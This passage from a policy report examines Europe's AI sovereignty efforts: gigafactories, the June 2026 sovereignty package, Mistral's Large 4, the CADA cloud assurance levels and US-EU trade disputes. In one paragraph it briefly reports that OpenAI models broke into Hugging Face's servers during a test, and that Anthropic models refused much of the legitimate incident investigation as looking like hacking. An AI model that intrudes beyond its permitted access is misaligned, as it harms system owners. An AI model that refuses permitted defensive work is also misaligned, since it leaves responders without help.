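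The governments were less ready than the companies. On 5 November the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, the body through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers, moved the deadline for one of the call's two lots again, to 4 February 2027. Its notice, *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), explains that member states needed time to finish their national budget procedures. The plan was to choose the winners early in 2027 and have the sites running within 18 months. With bids arriving in February, the sites now look more likely to be running by the end of 2028 than by the middle of that year.

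Europe's existing computing capacity is smaller than that of the planned gigafactories. In *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), EuroHPC lists 12 supercomputers, including JUPITER in Germany, and 19 "AI factories", centres that help researchers and small companies use such machines. JUPITER has about 24,000 Nvidia chips. According to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026), four of the new sites must have at least 75,000 advanced chips each and three must have at least 100,000 each, for a minimum of 600,000 in all.

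Stan (2026) notes in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid* that this would more than double the EU's AI compute. It would not do much for Europe's share of the world total. If each new chip did the work of five H100s, the seven sites would have the capacity of 3 million H100s, over a sixth of the 17.1 million that Stanford estimated for the whole world. But the world total has been growing 3.3-fold a year, and after two more years at that rate the seven sites would be less than 2% of it.

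### Whose computing it would be

The chips will be American. The Commission has signed memoranda of understanding with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm, and a senior official told Bertuzzi that Europe wants to build its own capacity but also "to do some AI right now". Bidders get credit for avoiding lock-in to one supplier, but in practice they may be choosing between two American suppliers.

Many of the customers may be American too. The tender allows hyperscalers to act as anchor customers, and Open Future points out that the services they sell from a gigafactory need not meet the tender's sovereignty conditions. The Commission has good reason to allow this, because European demand may not fill seven such sites in 2028, and an unused data centre loses money quickly as its chips age. Bidders who start with a few large customers must have a plan, with dates, for attracting more European ones.

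Europe would gain a right to a share of the computing time, which matters if compute becomes scarce. A French laboratory could use that share even if American customers were willing to pay more. But the rest of the capacity might serve the same companies that already dominate the European cloud market, which is an odd result for a policy meant to reduce dependence.

Open Future also questions whether Europe needs such facilities. A hospital that runs an existing model needs far fewer chips than a company that trains a new one, and it can use several small data centres as easily as a single huge one. The gigafactories make most sense if European developers are going to train frontier models.

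### The money in the June 2026 package

The Commission's tech sovereignty package of 3 June 2026 has larger headline figures than InvestAI. In the European Commission's *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience* (2026), von der Leyen justified the package by saying that Europe "cannot afford to depend on others" for the technology behind its hospitals and energy grids. Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) lists the sums and notes that they are mostly targets for how much investment to mobilise.

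| Purpose | Headline figure | State of the public money |
|---|---|---|
| Semiconductors | An additional €120 billion | Largely awaits the next EU budget |
| Data centres | €200 billion by 2036 | Officials expect most of it from private investors |
| Cloud, AI and gigafactories | €100 billion | €1 billion of EU money committed to gigafactories |
| Open-source software | €2 billion over seven years | Largely awaits the next EU budget |

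The main source of public money would be a new European Competitiveness Fund, which the Commission wants to include in the 2028–2034 budget. Officials call such money a "co-investment anchor", meaning that the EU invests first so that private investors feel safer following. This can work, and the EU has used it for roads and power lines. But it works best for projects that are already nearly profitable, and many investors doubt that European chip factories are.

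**Chips Act 2.0** would support advanced chip technology, help finance factories and try to increase demand for European chips. The first Chips Act, from 2023, aimed to raise the EU's share of world chip production to 20% by 2030. In 2025 the European Court of Auditors called that target very unlikely to be met, citing a Commission forecast of 11.7%. That July, Intel cancelled a €30 billion factory in Magdeburg for which Germany had offered around €10 billion in subsidies.

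More factories would not necessarily make Europe less dependent on foreign AI processors. The plant TSMC is building in Dresden, with up to €5 billion of German aid, will make chips for cars and industrial machines using older methods than AI processors require. To replace Nvidia, Europe would need a company that designs a competitive chip, a factory that can make it and software that developers are willing to use. Even a well-funded attempt would probably take until the 2030s.

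**The Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)** would make it easier to build data centres across the EU. The Commission's initial plan, set out in April 2025, was to at least triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years, with quicker permits for efficient sites. Tripling capacity would take growth of 25% a year over five years, or 17% over seven. Europe 2031 forecasts growth of 60% a year for European AI data centres alone, so the target is not especially ambitious for AI. However, it covers every type of data centre, including those that only store files.

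Quicker permits may be the most useful part of the package. They cost governments very little and would shorten the delays that hold up European data centres. But they would help every builder. Owners of new European data centres often lease them to Amazon, Microsoft and Google because those contracts pay back the investment sooner, according to the Commission's impact assessment, cited by Open Future. Without other measures, a law that triples European capacity could mostly help American cloud companies expand. CADA also contains rules on what public bodies may buy, which matter more to those companies.

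**The Open Source Strategy** covers software whose code anyone may inspect, change and reuse. In *Strengthening Europe's tech sovereignty* (2026), the European Commission says it will develop open-source alternatives in priority areas, pay for training and start-ups, and encourage public administrations to use the results. The €2 billion comes to under €300 million a year, far less than the sums for chips, but software is much cheaper to copy than a factory. If one ministry pays to improve an open-source office program, every other ministry in Europe can use the improvement for free, and no foreign government can withdraw the code.

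Neither CADA nor Chips Act 2.0 is law yet.

### One year of gigafactories against one year of Amazon

The EU and its member states intend to spend €10 billion on gigafactory computing time over about six and a half years, or €1.5 billion a year. That is about $1.75 billion a year at the exchange rate in BNN Bloomberg's *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026). Amazon planned capital spending of about $200 billion for 2026, or $550 million a day. At that rate, it would spend Europe's yearly amount in a little over three days and the entire €10 billion in three weeks.

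Adding the private money does not close the gap. The full €30 billion, meant to last until the early 2030s, equals about two months of Amazon's spending. *SpaceX pledges $74B for two AI campuses that face votes* (Sean, 2026) reports that SpaceX plans to spend more than $74 billion on sites in Arizona and Texas, over twice the gigafactory total. That sum is also a pledge, because both sites still face public votes on 9 December.

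The comparison is unfair to Europe in some ways. Amazon's total is private spending that includes warehouses and delivery equipment, and some of its data centres are in Europe. The European figure leaves out national programmes, existing supercomputers and what European companies spend for themselves. Amazon also needs enough computing for millions of customers around the world, much more than a government needs if it only wants to keep its hospitals working during a cut-off.

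In another respect, the comparison makes Europe look stronger than it is. Amazon has already placed orders for most of what it planned for the year, whereas four-fifths of the EU's share depends on a budget that does not exist yet.

### Mistral

Mistral is the only European company still developing large general-purpose models near the frontier. Three French researchers, one from Google DeepMind and two from Meta, founded it in Paris in April 2023. Its latest model, Mistral Large 4, has a trillion parameters, of which it uses 49 billion at a time. Mistral offered a preview on 6 October 2026 and released the weights at the end of the month.

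The best evidence on the quality of Mistral's Large 4 is mixed. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests whether a model can finish programming tasks by typing commands, it scored 41%, about the same as the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% (Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*). The preview of Large 4 had scored 28%, and Mistral attributes the gain to three more weeks of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from feedback.

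A company executive also called Large 4 the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, but Mistral's own chart of one independent index shows models from DeepSeek and Xiaomi ahead, with 57% and 56% against 51% for Large 4. On the same page, Large 4 narrowly leads some coding tests, so it seems fair to call it one of the best open-weight models at coding.

Large 4 does less well on broad tests. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave the preview 38 points on its general index, behind several Chinese open-weight models (Downing, 2026, *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*). The finished version now has 26 points (Artificial Analysis' *Mistral*), but the firm made the index harder in between, so the lower score does not mean the model got worse.

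The preview also cost over four times as much per task as open-weight models of similar ability, and LeMagIT's *Open weight* (2026) called running costs the model's biggest flaw. Mistral has since made the model more economical, and on coding tasks it now uses 47% fewer tokens (the word fragments that models process) than GLM-5.3.

Mistral achieved this with very little hardware. The company says it trained Large 4 on 3,800 Nvidia chips in its own European data centres, in a cluster that draws 10 megawatts. A large gigafactory would have at least 26 times as many chips. Mistral's result is the strongest argument for building gigafactories, because it suggests that at least one European developer could use them well. It also suggests that catching up with Chinese open-weight models takes less money than many officials assume.

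Mistral is growing fast. In March it completed an $830 million loan to buy 13,800 Nvidia processors (Laurent, 2026, *Mistral réunit 722 millions d'euros pour financer l'achat de 13 800 GPU*). In September it raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, and in *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* it calls this the largest share sale ever by a European technology company. The €3 billion would pay for about three of the largest training runs, at the cost of nearly $1 billion each that Lagarde mentioned.

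Mistral has both European and foreign investors. South Korea's Samsung led its September funding round, and the Dutch company ASML had led the one before. Another main investor was the Scaleup Europe Fund, which the EU set up with private investors. American shareholders include Nvidia, the venture firms a16z and General Catalyst, and funds managed by BlackRock. Microsoft is now a large customer. It agreed in July to use part of Mistral's European computing capacity in a deal worth several billion dollars, according to La Clé Publique's *Mistral lève 3 milliards pour sa capacité de calcul européenne* (2026).

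Some of these ties give Washington more leverage than others. American shareholders cannot take back money that Mistral has already spent, and no one can recall weights that customers have downloaded. If Microsoft had to cancel its contract, Mistral would lose revenue and might have trouble paying for its data centres. If Nvidia had to stop deliveries, Mistral's customers would notice nothing at first, but Mistral could not train much larger models and would fall far behind within a few years.

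### Aleph Alpha and Cohere

Aleph Alpha, a company from Heidelberg, was once Germany's answer to OpenAI. In 2023 it announced about $500 million in funding, though much of that was research money and future orders rather than equity. It could not keep up with the cost of training ever larger models, and in 2024 it turned to software that helps companies and public authorities use AI, including models from other developers.

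In 2026 Aleph Alpha agreed to merge with Cohere, a larger company from Toronto that sells language models to businesses. The two fit together well, because Cohere has models that customers can run on their own servers, while Aleph Alpha has German public-sector clients and a powerful backer in the Schwarz Group, the retailer that owns Lidl. The drawback for Germany is that most decisions about the next model will be made in Canada.

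| | Mistral | Cohere with Aleph Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia | Mainly Nvidia |
| Computing | Its own European data centres | Customers' own servers and rented clouds, including American ones |
| Capital | Korean, European and American | Canadian, German and American, including Nvidia |

A Canadian owner still poses a different risk from an American one. Canada has much less power to coerce Germany, and it has the same reason to worry about Washington, because the June 2026 order also shut Canadians out of Anthropic's models. A German ministry that runs Cohere's models on servers it controls would be about as safe from a sudden cut-off as one that runs Mistral's, but it would be less sure of having a say in what the company builds next.

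### EuroStack and the price of partial independence

EuroStack is a proposal to build a European alternative at every layer, from chips and cloud to models and applications. A version that the Bertelsmann Foundation published in 2025 would cost about €300 billion over ten years. Its supporters argue that Europe has failed by treating the layers separately. A European chip designer needs data centres that will buy its chips, the data centres need software companies as tenants, and those companies need customers. If each waits for the others, none of them grows. A coordinated programme could create supply and demand at the same time.

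Critics usually object that full independence would cost far more than EuroStack's €300 billion. The Chamber of Progress, a lobby group that American technology companies help to fund, put the cost at more than €5 trillion. The group has an interest in the matter, but Lagarde's upper estimate for data centres and chips alone is also twice EuroStack's figure. On these estimates, EuroStack could pay for a useful European industry but not a fully independent one.

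Supporters of partial independence reply that Europe doesn't need all the layers to have a choice. A simple calculation shows that they have a good point. Suppose an American model is worth €10 million a year to a hospital group, and a European substitute would provide 80% of that value. A six-month cut-off would cost the group €5 million without the substitute, but only €1 million with it ready to run. Even though it is weaker, the substitute removes four-fifths of the damage, and so most of the leverage.

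Access can also fail for reasons unrelated to Washington. In July 2026, during a test, OpenAI's models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models. Hugging Face's staff tried to investigate with Anthropic's models, which refused much of the work because it looked like hacking. The staff switched to a Chinese open-weight model, Nolan reports. A European company in the same position could now use Large 4, a European model, though it should test the model in advance.

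A substitute costs money even when nobody uses it, because the organisation must keep enough computing capacity available, train staff and regularly check that its software works with the second model. European computing may also cost more. Given the electricity price gap in Draghi's report, a chip and four years of power for it cost roughly 17% more in Europe than in the United States, excluding buildings, staff and the provider's profit. This premium is small compared with the loss in the hospital example if a cut-off is at all likely, but it is hard to justify for a company that thinks the risk is one in a thousand.

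Partial capacity works less well against a long embargo on chips. Governments would have perhaps three or four years to reach an agreement with Washington, find chips elsewhere or finish their own design before the processors already in Europe became outdated.

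## European buying rules and the American reaction

A European cloud company can serve as a substitute in a crisis only if it has enough customers to stay in business until then. Public bodies could be those customers, and the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA) would determine which cloud services they may buy. Its buying rules threaten American sales more directly than anything else in the Commission's June 2026 package, so they are a good test of how Washington reacts to European policy.

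### Four levels for cloud services

CADA would sort cloud services into four "Union assurance levels". The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) list the criteria, which mostly get stricter with each level.

| Level | Main requirements | Who checks | Foreign-owned provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Company established in the EU; servers and data in the EU unless the customer asks otherwise | The provider itself | Allowed |
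| 2 | Staff and technical support also in the EU; a recognised security certificate where one exists | Independent auditor | Allowed if it proves that its owner's country cannot read the data, interrupt the service or impose sanctions through it |
| 3 | Staff are EU citizens | Independent auditor | Only from countries the Commission has approved |
| 4 | No foreign control over how the software develops; a higher security certificate | Independent auditor | Excluded |

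Even level 1 would probably exclude Chinese cloud companies but not American ones. Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) notes that a foreign-controlled provider must guarantee that it does not have to report unexploited software flaws to foreign authorities. China has required companies to report such flaws to the government since 2021.

The criteria do not cover hardware at any level, so a service that runs entirely on Nvidia chips can reach level 4. Leaving hardware out is realistic because Europe has no equivalent chips of its own, but it means that even the strictest level offers no protection if Washington stops chip deliveries.

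For levels 2 to 4, the provider chooses and pays the auditor. The country where the provider has its main EU office then decides whether to recognise the service for the whole EU. Ireland would probably make some of the most important decisions, because Microsoft and Google run their European businesses largely from there. It also collects a great deal of tax from American technology companies. Other member states can object, and the Commission can settle the dispute.

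### Whether an American provider can qualify

American companies should have little trouble with level 1 but more with levels 3 and 4. The Commission can approve a country for level 3 only if the country meets six conditions. Among other things, the country must have no measures that force a provider to interrupt its service or apply sanctions the EU does not accept. It must not hold back state-of-the-art technology, and it must give European cloud companies equal access to its public contracts.

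The United States does not appear to meet the first two of these conditions, given the sanctions on the International Criminal Court's prosecutor and the June order against Anthropic. Digital commissioner Henna Virkkunen also said "it is difficult for American companies to reach level 3" because of the CLOUD Act and its reach over data stored abroad, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services*.

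A very strict reading might exclude almost every country, since Britain and Japan can also order companies to apply sanctions. The Commission would presumably approve close partners whose sanctions mostly match the EU's. It could therefore offer a place on the list in negotiations.

Lawyers will have the most to argue about at level 2. Amazon could say that its German company and customer-held encryption keys prevent American interference. Sceptics would reply that American law still binds the parent company. In the preamble to CADA, the European Commission sides with the sceptics, saying that such tailored services "do not address the core sovereignty issues". But auditors and national authorities would decide individual cases, and the level 2 criteria clearly imply that some foreign-owned providers can pass.

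The draft rules may admit American software more readily than American companies. The French defence company Thales controls S3NS, which runs Google's cloud software in French data centres. Level 3 allows foreign software if the provider blocks remote features that could disrupt the service, has the security-relevant parts audited and keeps a plan for replacing the software. Google could lose a ministry as a direct customer and still earn money from it through S3NS. An auditor might object, because under the draft auditors must look for control through commercial links as well as shares, and Google arguably controls a service that cannot run for long without its updates.

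### A ministry buys cloud for health records

Under CADA, a health ministry that wanted to put patient records in the cloud would have to wait until its government had assessed the risks. Every member state would have to make this assessment within a year of the law's entry into force and every two years afterwards. It would cover how sensitive the data is, what harm unlawful foreign access could do, and what would happen if the service stopped.

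If the government finds that the activity helps preserve "public order", the ministry has to buy at level 2, 3 or 4. Otherwise it can buy at level 1. *The Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*, by the law firm Eubelius, lists health among the sectors where a higher level may be necessary. A national store of patient records would almost certainly need a higher level, though a small clinic's appointment calendar might not.

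The level largely determines who can bid. The table gives a likely reading of the draft, which auditors could interpret differently.

| Offer | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An American company's ordinary cloud | Unlikely | No | No |
| Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud | Disputed | No | No |
| S3NS, with Google's software | Probably | Possibly | No |
| A European provider such as Scaleway | Probably | Probably | Depends on its software |

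If the government chooses level 3, Amazon and Microsoft cannot win the contract under their own names. The Commission can overrule the government and set a higher level if it chooses level 2 to keep them in the competition.

The ministry can still buy an unrecognised service if no adequate recognised one exists, if a similar tender in the previous year brought no suitable bids, or if complying would be disproportionately expensive. The article on exceptions gives no figure for "disproportionate", so a ministry that prefers Microsoft might try to show that a European service costs too much, though the draft describes the use of these exceptions as exceptional.

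If the records are already on a service below the required level, the ministry has at most 12 months to move them. That deadline is tight, since France expects to need most of a year to move its Health Data Hub.

The levels apply to cloud services, so they affect AI mainly when a provider delivers it through the cloud. If the ministry wanted an assistant that summarises records, a level 3 provider could probably offer an American model. But if the model counts as security-relevant software, the provider would need a written plan for replacing it in case the US government restricted it. From level 2 upwards, the rules also bar foreign companies from training their AI on data generated by the ministry's use of the service.

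A milder rule would apply directly to AI. Public bodies buying innovative cloud services or AI systems would have to give bidders credit for strengthening European technology. The Commission suggests at most 15 points out of 120. The draft says these points must not be decisive, but they could easily decide a close contest. For example, an American bid that scored 92 of the other 105 points could lose, 95 to 92, to a European bid that scored 80 and earned all 15.

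### The law's progress and its critics

CADA is still a proposal. Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments vote, decide on it as equals, according to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act*. Jones Day's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026) gives a target of late 2027 for final adoption. Jones Day's *EU Proposes Tech Sovereignty Package with Major Implications for Digital Markets* says that 18 to 24 months would not be unusual, which could mean adoption in June 2028. Most rules would apply a year after the law enters into force, and public bodies would then have up to another year to change providers. A ministry might not have to leave an unsuitable provider until late 2029 or 2030.

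In November 2026, Parliament debated how the law could give Europe more control over essential technologies and help European companies compete globally, as Euronews' *EU lawmakers push to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign cloud providers* (2026) reports. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a briefing updated on 18 November, says that both Parliament and the Council had called for stronger digital sovereignty before the Commission proposed the law. The briefing finds that several groups in the EU support the law, and that the critics who call it discriminatory are mostly from outside the EU.

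Governments may agree on the goal and still disagree about ownership rules, as they did over an earlier plan for a common EU security certificate for cloud services. Some drafts would have reserved the highest grade for providers immune to foreign law. Hartholt (2023) reported in *EU weert Amerikaanse cloud toch niet* that several member states opposed the plan in the Council. France had pushed for strict rules, while countries such as the Netherlands and Ireland worried about losing access to good services. A 2024 draft dropped the ownership requirements. CADA brings them back in a separate law, but the common certificate does not exist yet, so CADA would temporarily rely on national ones.

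European telecoms companies support CADA because many of them sell cloud services. Their association, Connect Europe (2026), welcomes common sovereignty criteria and the use of public demand, but wants the requirements to be "ambitious but proportionate". It also fears that special zones for new data centres would favour a few very large builders.

Some of the sharpest European critics say the law is too weak. In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), Irion of the University of Amsterdam and Zuzanna Warso of the think tank Open Future conclude that CADA is likely to preserve the status quo. They argue that the Commission treats dependence as a problem of information security, and that the "public order" test keeps many public activities away from the higher levels. Researchers at the University of Amsterdam also worry about the environmental and social effects of building data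 centres quickly (University of Amsterdam, *EU plan for cloud and AI falls short on digital autonomy*, 2026).

American industry expects the law to have a real effect. The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group whose members include large American technology companies, responded on the day of the proposal with *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (2026).

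Irion or CCIA could turn out to be right, depending on the national risk assessments. If governments leave most purchases at level 1, Amazon and Microsoft will lose little. As a rough illustration, suppose public bodies account for a fifth of Europe's €61 billion cloud market and a quarter of their spending needs level 3 or 4. The law would then close about €3 billion a year, or 5% of the market, to American-owned providers. The effect could grow if banks and energy companies copied the public sector, as the Commission expects some regulated industries to do. The draft would also let the Commission require risk assessments from some private companies later.

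### Is it discrimination?

The case for CCIA's charge is easy to see at level 3, where an American-owned provider could have better security than a European competitor and still be ineligible because of who owns it. The EU and the United States have both signed the World Trade Organization's agreement on government procurement, promising not to discriminate against each other's suppliers in the contracts it covers.

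The Commission answers that the same agreement allows measures necessary to protect public order. A government may reasonably want to prevent a foreign state from reading its police files or cutting off access to them. Hogan Lovells' *The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* adds that the law is based on risk and does not exclude non-EU providers outright. CMS's *Balancing sovereignty and innovation* likewise says that exposure to foreign law determines which contracts a provider can compete for, but that the lower levels stay open. The United States also restricts foreign-owned contractors' access to classified work, so it can hardly object to the principle.

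This defence works well for police files and patient records, but less well for some other parts of CADA. It is hard to see why public order requires giving bidders extra points for using chips designed or made in Europe. The Commission also writes that public purchases signal the direction of the market, which sounds more like industrial policy than security. If the dispute reached a trade tribunal, the EU would have to show that milder measures, such as encryption with customer-held keys, would not be enough. It has a good argument in the case of AI, because encryption helps much less there.

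### The quarrel over digital rules

American officials were already angry about two other European laws. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) imposes special duties on "gatekeepers", very large platforms that other businesses need to reach customers. Apple, for instance, must let app developers tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to deal with illegal content and to be open about how they work. Companies can be fined up to 10% of worldwide turnover under the DMA and 6% under the DSA.

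American officials say that the DMA singles out American companies and that the DSA censors Americans. Most gatekeepers under the DMA are American. Burwell and Propp (2026) recall in *Digital sovereignty*, an Atlantic Council report, that some European politicians openly wanted to counter the dominance of American firms. But the DMA selects companies mainly by size, and it also covers ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok.

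The costs are uncertain. Steptoe, an American law firm, estimates that American technology companies spend up to $50 billion a year complying with the two laws. The firm assumes that they spend 2% of their worldwide revenue on compliance, so the estimate is closer to a guess than a measurement. It also puts DMA fines in 2025 at €3.65 billion, but most of that seems to be a €2.95 billion fine on Google under ordinary competition law. The DMA fines on Apple and Meta came to €700 million.

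### Washington's moves since February 2025

On 21 February 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum against foreign fines, taxes and rules that he considered unfair to American companies. He told the US Trade Representative to look at taxes on digital services and consider tariffs in response. The White House said the EU's Digital Markets Act and Digital Services Act would also face scrutiny.

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July. The plan has three parts, covering faster innovation, more infrastructure and American leadership abroad. The last part recommends selling allies the whole range of American AI, from chips and models to applications and standards, so they do not buy from China. Trump signed an order the same day to create an export programme. Groups of companies can propose complete packages of chips, data-centre services, models and applications, and the government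 can help with loans and diplomacy. The programme's stated aim is to compete with China, but a European government that bought a complete package would also depend more on American suppliers for several layers of AI technology at once.

Four days later, Trump and von der Leyen agreed on a trade deal at Trump's golf resort in Turnberry, Scotland. Most European goods would face an American tariff of 15%, half the rate he had threatened. In a joint statement in August, the EU said it planned to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and to align its technology security rules with America's. At current exchange rates, $40 billion is more than the planned cost of all seven AI gigafactories. The two sides promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", but the EU insisted that this did not include the DMA or the DSA.

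Trump made further threats after the deal. On 25 August he threatened new tariffs and restrictions on exports of American chips against countries with digital taxes or rules that he said discriminated against American technology. In September he threatened an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the Trade Representative investigate foreign practices that burden American commerce and then impose tariffs or restrict services.

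Section 301 tariffs take time to impose because the law requires an investigation and consultations. But they have a firmer legal basis than many of Trump's other tariffs, which has mattered more since February 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind those other tariffs did not authorise them. Section 301 has also worked as a threat before. The first Trump administration used it against France's digital tax, announcing tariffs on French goods such as cosmetics and handbags, then suspended them before anyone paid.

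In December 2025 the Trade Representative's office named European companies that could face fees or restrictions in America, including Mistral and the software company SAP. A week later the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner and one of the main architects of the DSA, from entering the country.

On 19 November 2026 Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. He was talking about AI regulation in general, whereas CADA mostly regulates what governments buy, so the speech is hard to read as a reply to it.

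### One cycle, link by link

The events between August 2025 and June 2026 come closest to a full cycle of action and reaction.

| Date | Move | Link to an earlier move |
|---|---|---|
| 25 August 2025 | Trump threatens tariffs and chip restrictions over digital rules | Documented: he refers to digital taxes, services and markets laws |
| 26 August | European officials defend their right to make their own rules | Documented: a direct reply |
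| 5 September | Commission fines Google €2.95 billion | None needed: the case dates from 2021 |
| 5 September | Trump threatens a Section 301 investigation | Documented: he cites the fine |
| 18 November | France and Germany hold a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin | Inferred |
| 24 November | Commerce Secretary Lutnick links steel tariffs to digital rules | Documented for the rules, inferred for the summit |
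| 3 June 2026 | Commission proposes CADA | Partly documented |
| 3 June | CCIA calls it discriminatory | Documented, but this is industry and not the government |

Lutnick suggested in Brussels that the United States might lower its 50% tariffs on steel and aluminium if the EU relaxed its digital rules. According to Steptoe, the EU believes such a condition violates the Turnberry deal.

The idea of a race depends most on the link from American pressure to CADA. Fear of foreign governments is part of the Commission's official reasoning, since the preamble lists political and economic coercion, such as embargoes and sanctions, among the dangers of relying on foreign clouds. Burwell and Propp also conclude that American hostility has sped up Europe's attempts to become less dependent. But Mario Draghi had recommended a cloud and AI law in 2024, before Trump returned to office, and the Commission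 set out its first plans in April 2025. American threats cannot explain why the law exists, but they probably help to explain its strict ownership rules, though the French had wanted similar ones for years.

The cycle of action and reaction is well documented for fines and tariffs, where both sides say what they are reacting to, but the evidence for it in AI is weaker. Washington's threats were mostly about app stores, search engines and taxes, and its export programme was a response to China. Europe's response was mainly about who may store government data, and none of this required either side to train a more powerful model.

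### What holds both sides back

Europeans hesitate because they need American protection. American nuclear weapons, satellites and intelligence are central to NATO's defence of Europe, and Ukraine relies on American weapons and intelligence in its war with Russia. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, defended the Turnberry deal partly by saying that it was also about security and Ukraine. His remark is unusually direct evidence that military dependence affected trade policy. It is less certain that this dependence will also soften CADA, since Russia's war could equally convince governments that they must control their own data.

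The EU could still do a lot of damage. American technology companies earn around a quarter of their revenue in Europe, and Steptoe puts the American technology surplus with the EU at $30 billion a year. The Anti-Coercion Instrument, a 2023 law that has never been used, would let the EU restrict American services or exclude American companies from public contracts. The EU could also hold back ASML's chipmaking machines. But European hospitals would suffer if American cloud services became more expensive or disappeared, so Steptoe expects any escalation to be limited.

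The member states also restrain each other. To adopt CADA or use the Anti-Coercion Instrument, the EU needs the support of at least 15 of its 27 governments, representing at least 65% of its population. At least four governments with more than 35% of the population can block either. Germany has nearly a fifth of the EU's people, so its support would make blocking much easier. Ireland depends on American investment, and countries near Russia depend heavily on American troops. Burwell and Propp note that most governments have been reluctant to discriminate against American companies, partly because there are few local alternatives.

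These splits may be narrowing. Germany and the Netherlands used to resist protectionism and common industrial policy, but according to Steptoe they have led efforts to replace American office software with open-source European products. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein is replacing foreign software throughout its administration.

American companies also have reason to restrain their own government. A tariff on European cars does not help Microsoft if it persuades a German ministry to look for another supplier. Steptoe thinks the indirect fight will most likely continue. If it does, American companies could lose business and pay more to comply with European rules. If European governments build open-source alternatives, European users could lose efficiency and face more security flaws, at least at first.

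The EU and the United States also continue to cooperate. They agreed on a trade arrangement for critical minerals in April 2026, and the Trump administration has explored working with the EU on AI safety, including checks on new models. But the Turnberry deal remains fragile. The European Parliament attached conditions to it, which have since been softened, according to Steptoe. They now include expiry in December 2029 and suspension if the United States has not carried out its side by the end of 2026.

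### Whether Washington needs Europe

In *Why the United States Needs Europe*, an article for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, Bosticco (2026) argues that threatening Europe is bad strategy. He describes Europe as a vast market for American technology and a coproducer of it. He thinks that to outcompete China, the United States should give allies a stake in building the technology and stop exploiting their dependence.

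Much of the evidence supports him. American chip designers rely on factories that use ASML's machines. White House officials have also defined success in AI as a large share of the world market, which they can hardly achieve if Europeans decide American suppliers are a risk. A few billion euros of European government contracts matter less to that goal than the confidence of private customers who might follow their governments' example.

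An American official could argue that threats have worked so far. The EU accepted a 15% tariff at Turnberry and still announced plans to buy $40 billion of American chips. Europeans have few other places to buy advanced chips, and most of their governments trust China even less than they trust Trump.

But what Europe has to buy now differs from what it will choose to buy later. Chips are the purchase Europeans can least avoid, so the $40 billion is weak evidence that they are willing to depend on American clouds and models, where they have more choice. CADA's level 3 conditions would also give Washington something to negotiate for. If the United States promised by law not to interrupt services or use them to impose its own sanctions, and limited its access to European data, American cloud companies could compete for many of the contracts they now expect to lose. Such a promise would reduce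 American leverage, which is probably why the companies want it more than their government does.

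## When competition makes AI less safe: theory and models

Competition makes AI more dangerous when someone cuts back on testing or safeguards to go faster, but a quarrel over cloud contracts or tariffs does not by itself do this. Political scientists and economists have theories about when rivals sacrifice safety for speed. Most of these theories are about two hostile powers or a few similar laboratories, so it is not obvious what they imply about an ally that is well behind.

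### The security dilemma

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the American political scientist Robert Jervis argued that states have to protect themselves because there are no international police to protect them, and that many of the ways they do so make other states less safe. Britain needed a strong navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also seize Germany's colonies and stop its trade. When Germany built a powerful navy before the First World War, Britain saw it as preparation for an invasion.

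When each side answers the other's precautions with more of its own, they enter what Jervis called a spiral. Charles Glaser's *The Security Dilemma Revisited* stresses that this can happen between states that want nothing except security. It often starts when a government that knows its own intentions are peaceful assumes everyone else knows this too, and so treats any objection as proof of bad intentions. In 1949 Secretary of State Dean Acheson told the Senate that only a country planning aggression had reason to fear NATO. Similarly, an American official who would never cut off a German hospital may conclude that Germans who want their own cloud are simply protectionists.

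According to Jervis, a spiral gets worse when others cannot tell defensive steps from offensive ones, and when there is an advantage in attacking, especially in attacking first. In 1914 Europe's armies believed that whoever moved first could disrupt the other side's mobilisation, so waiting seemed dangerous even to governments that did not want a war.

The security dilemma is much weaker between states that see each other as allies. After Hitler came to power, Britain and France each felt safer when the other armed. Jervis also warned against assuming that hostile states always act out of fear, since the British had mistakenly treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances.

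### Which AI investments look defensive

Jervis's clearest examples of defensive weapons are things that cannot cross a border, such as forts. AI has few equivalents, because the chips that run a hospital's AI assistant can also train a new model. How an American official interprets a European project also depends on whether the official worries about capability or market share.

| European investment | To an official worried about capability | To an official worried about market share |
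|---|---|---|
| A spare model that a hospital keeps ready | Harmless | A small loss of sales |
| Many small data centres that run existing models | Mostly harmless | Bad for Amazon, good for Nvidia |
| One site with 100,000 advanced chips | Could train a frontier model | A very large order for Nvidia |
| A European rival to Nvidia's chips | A loss of leverage, years from now | A serious threat |
| Plans to withhold ASML's machines | A threat | A threat |

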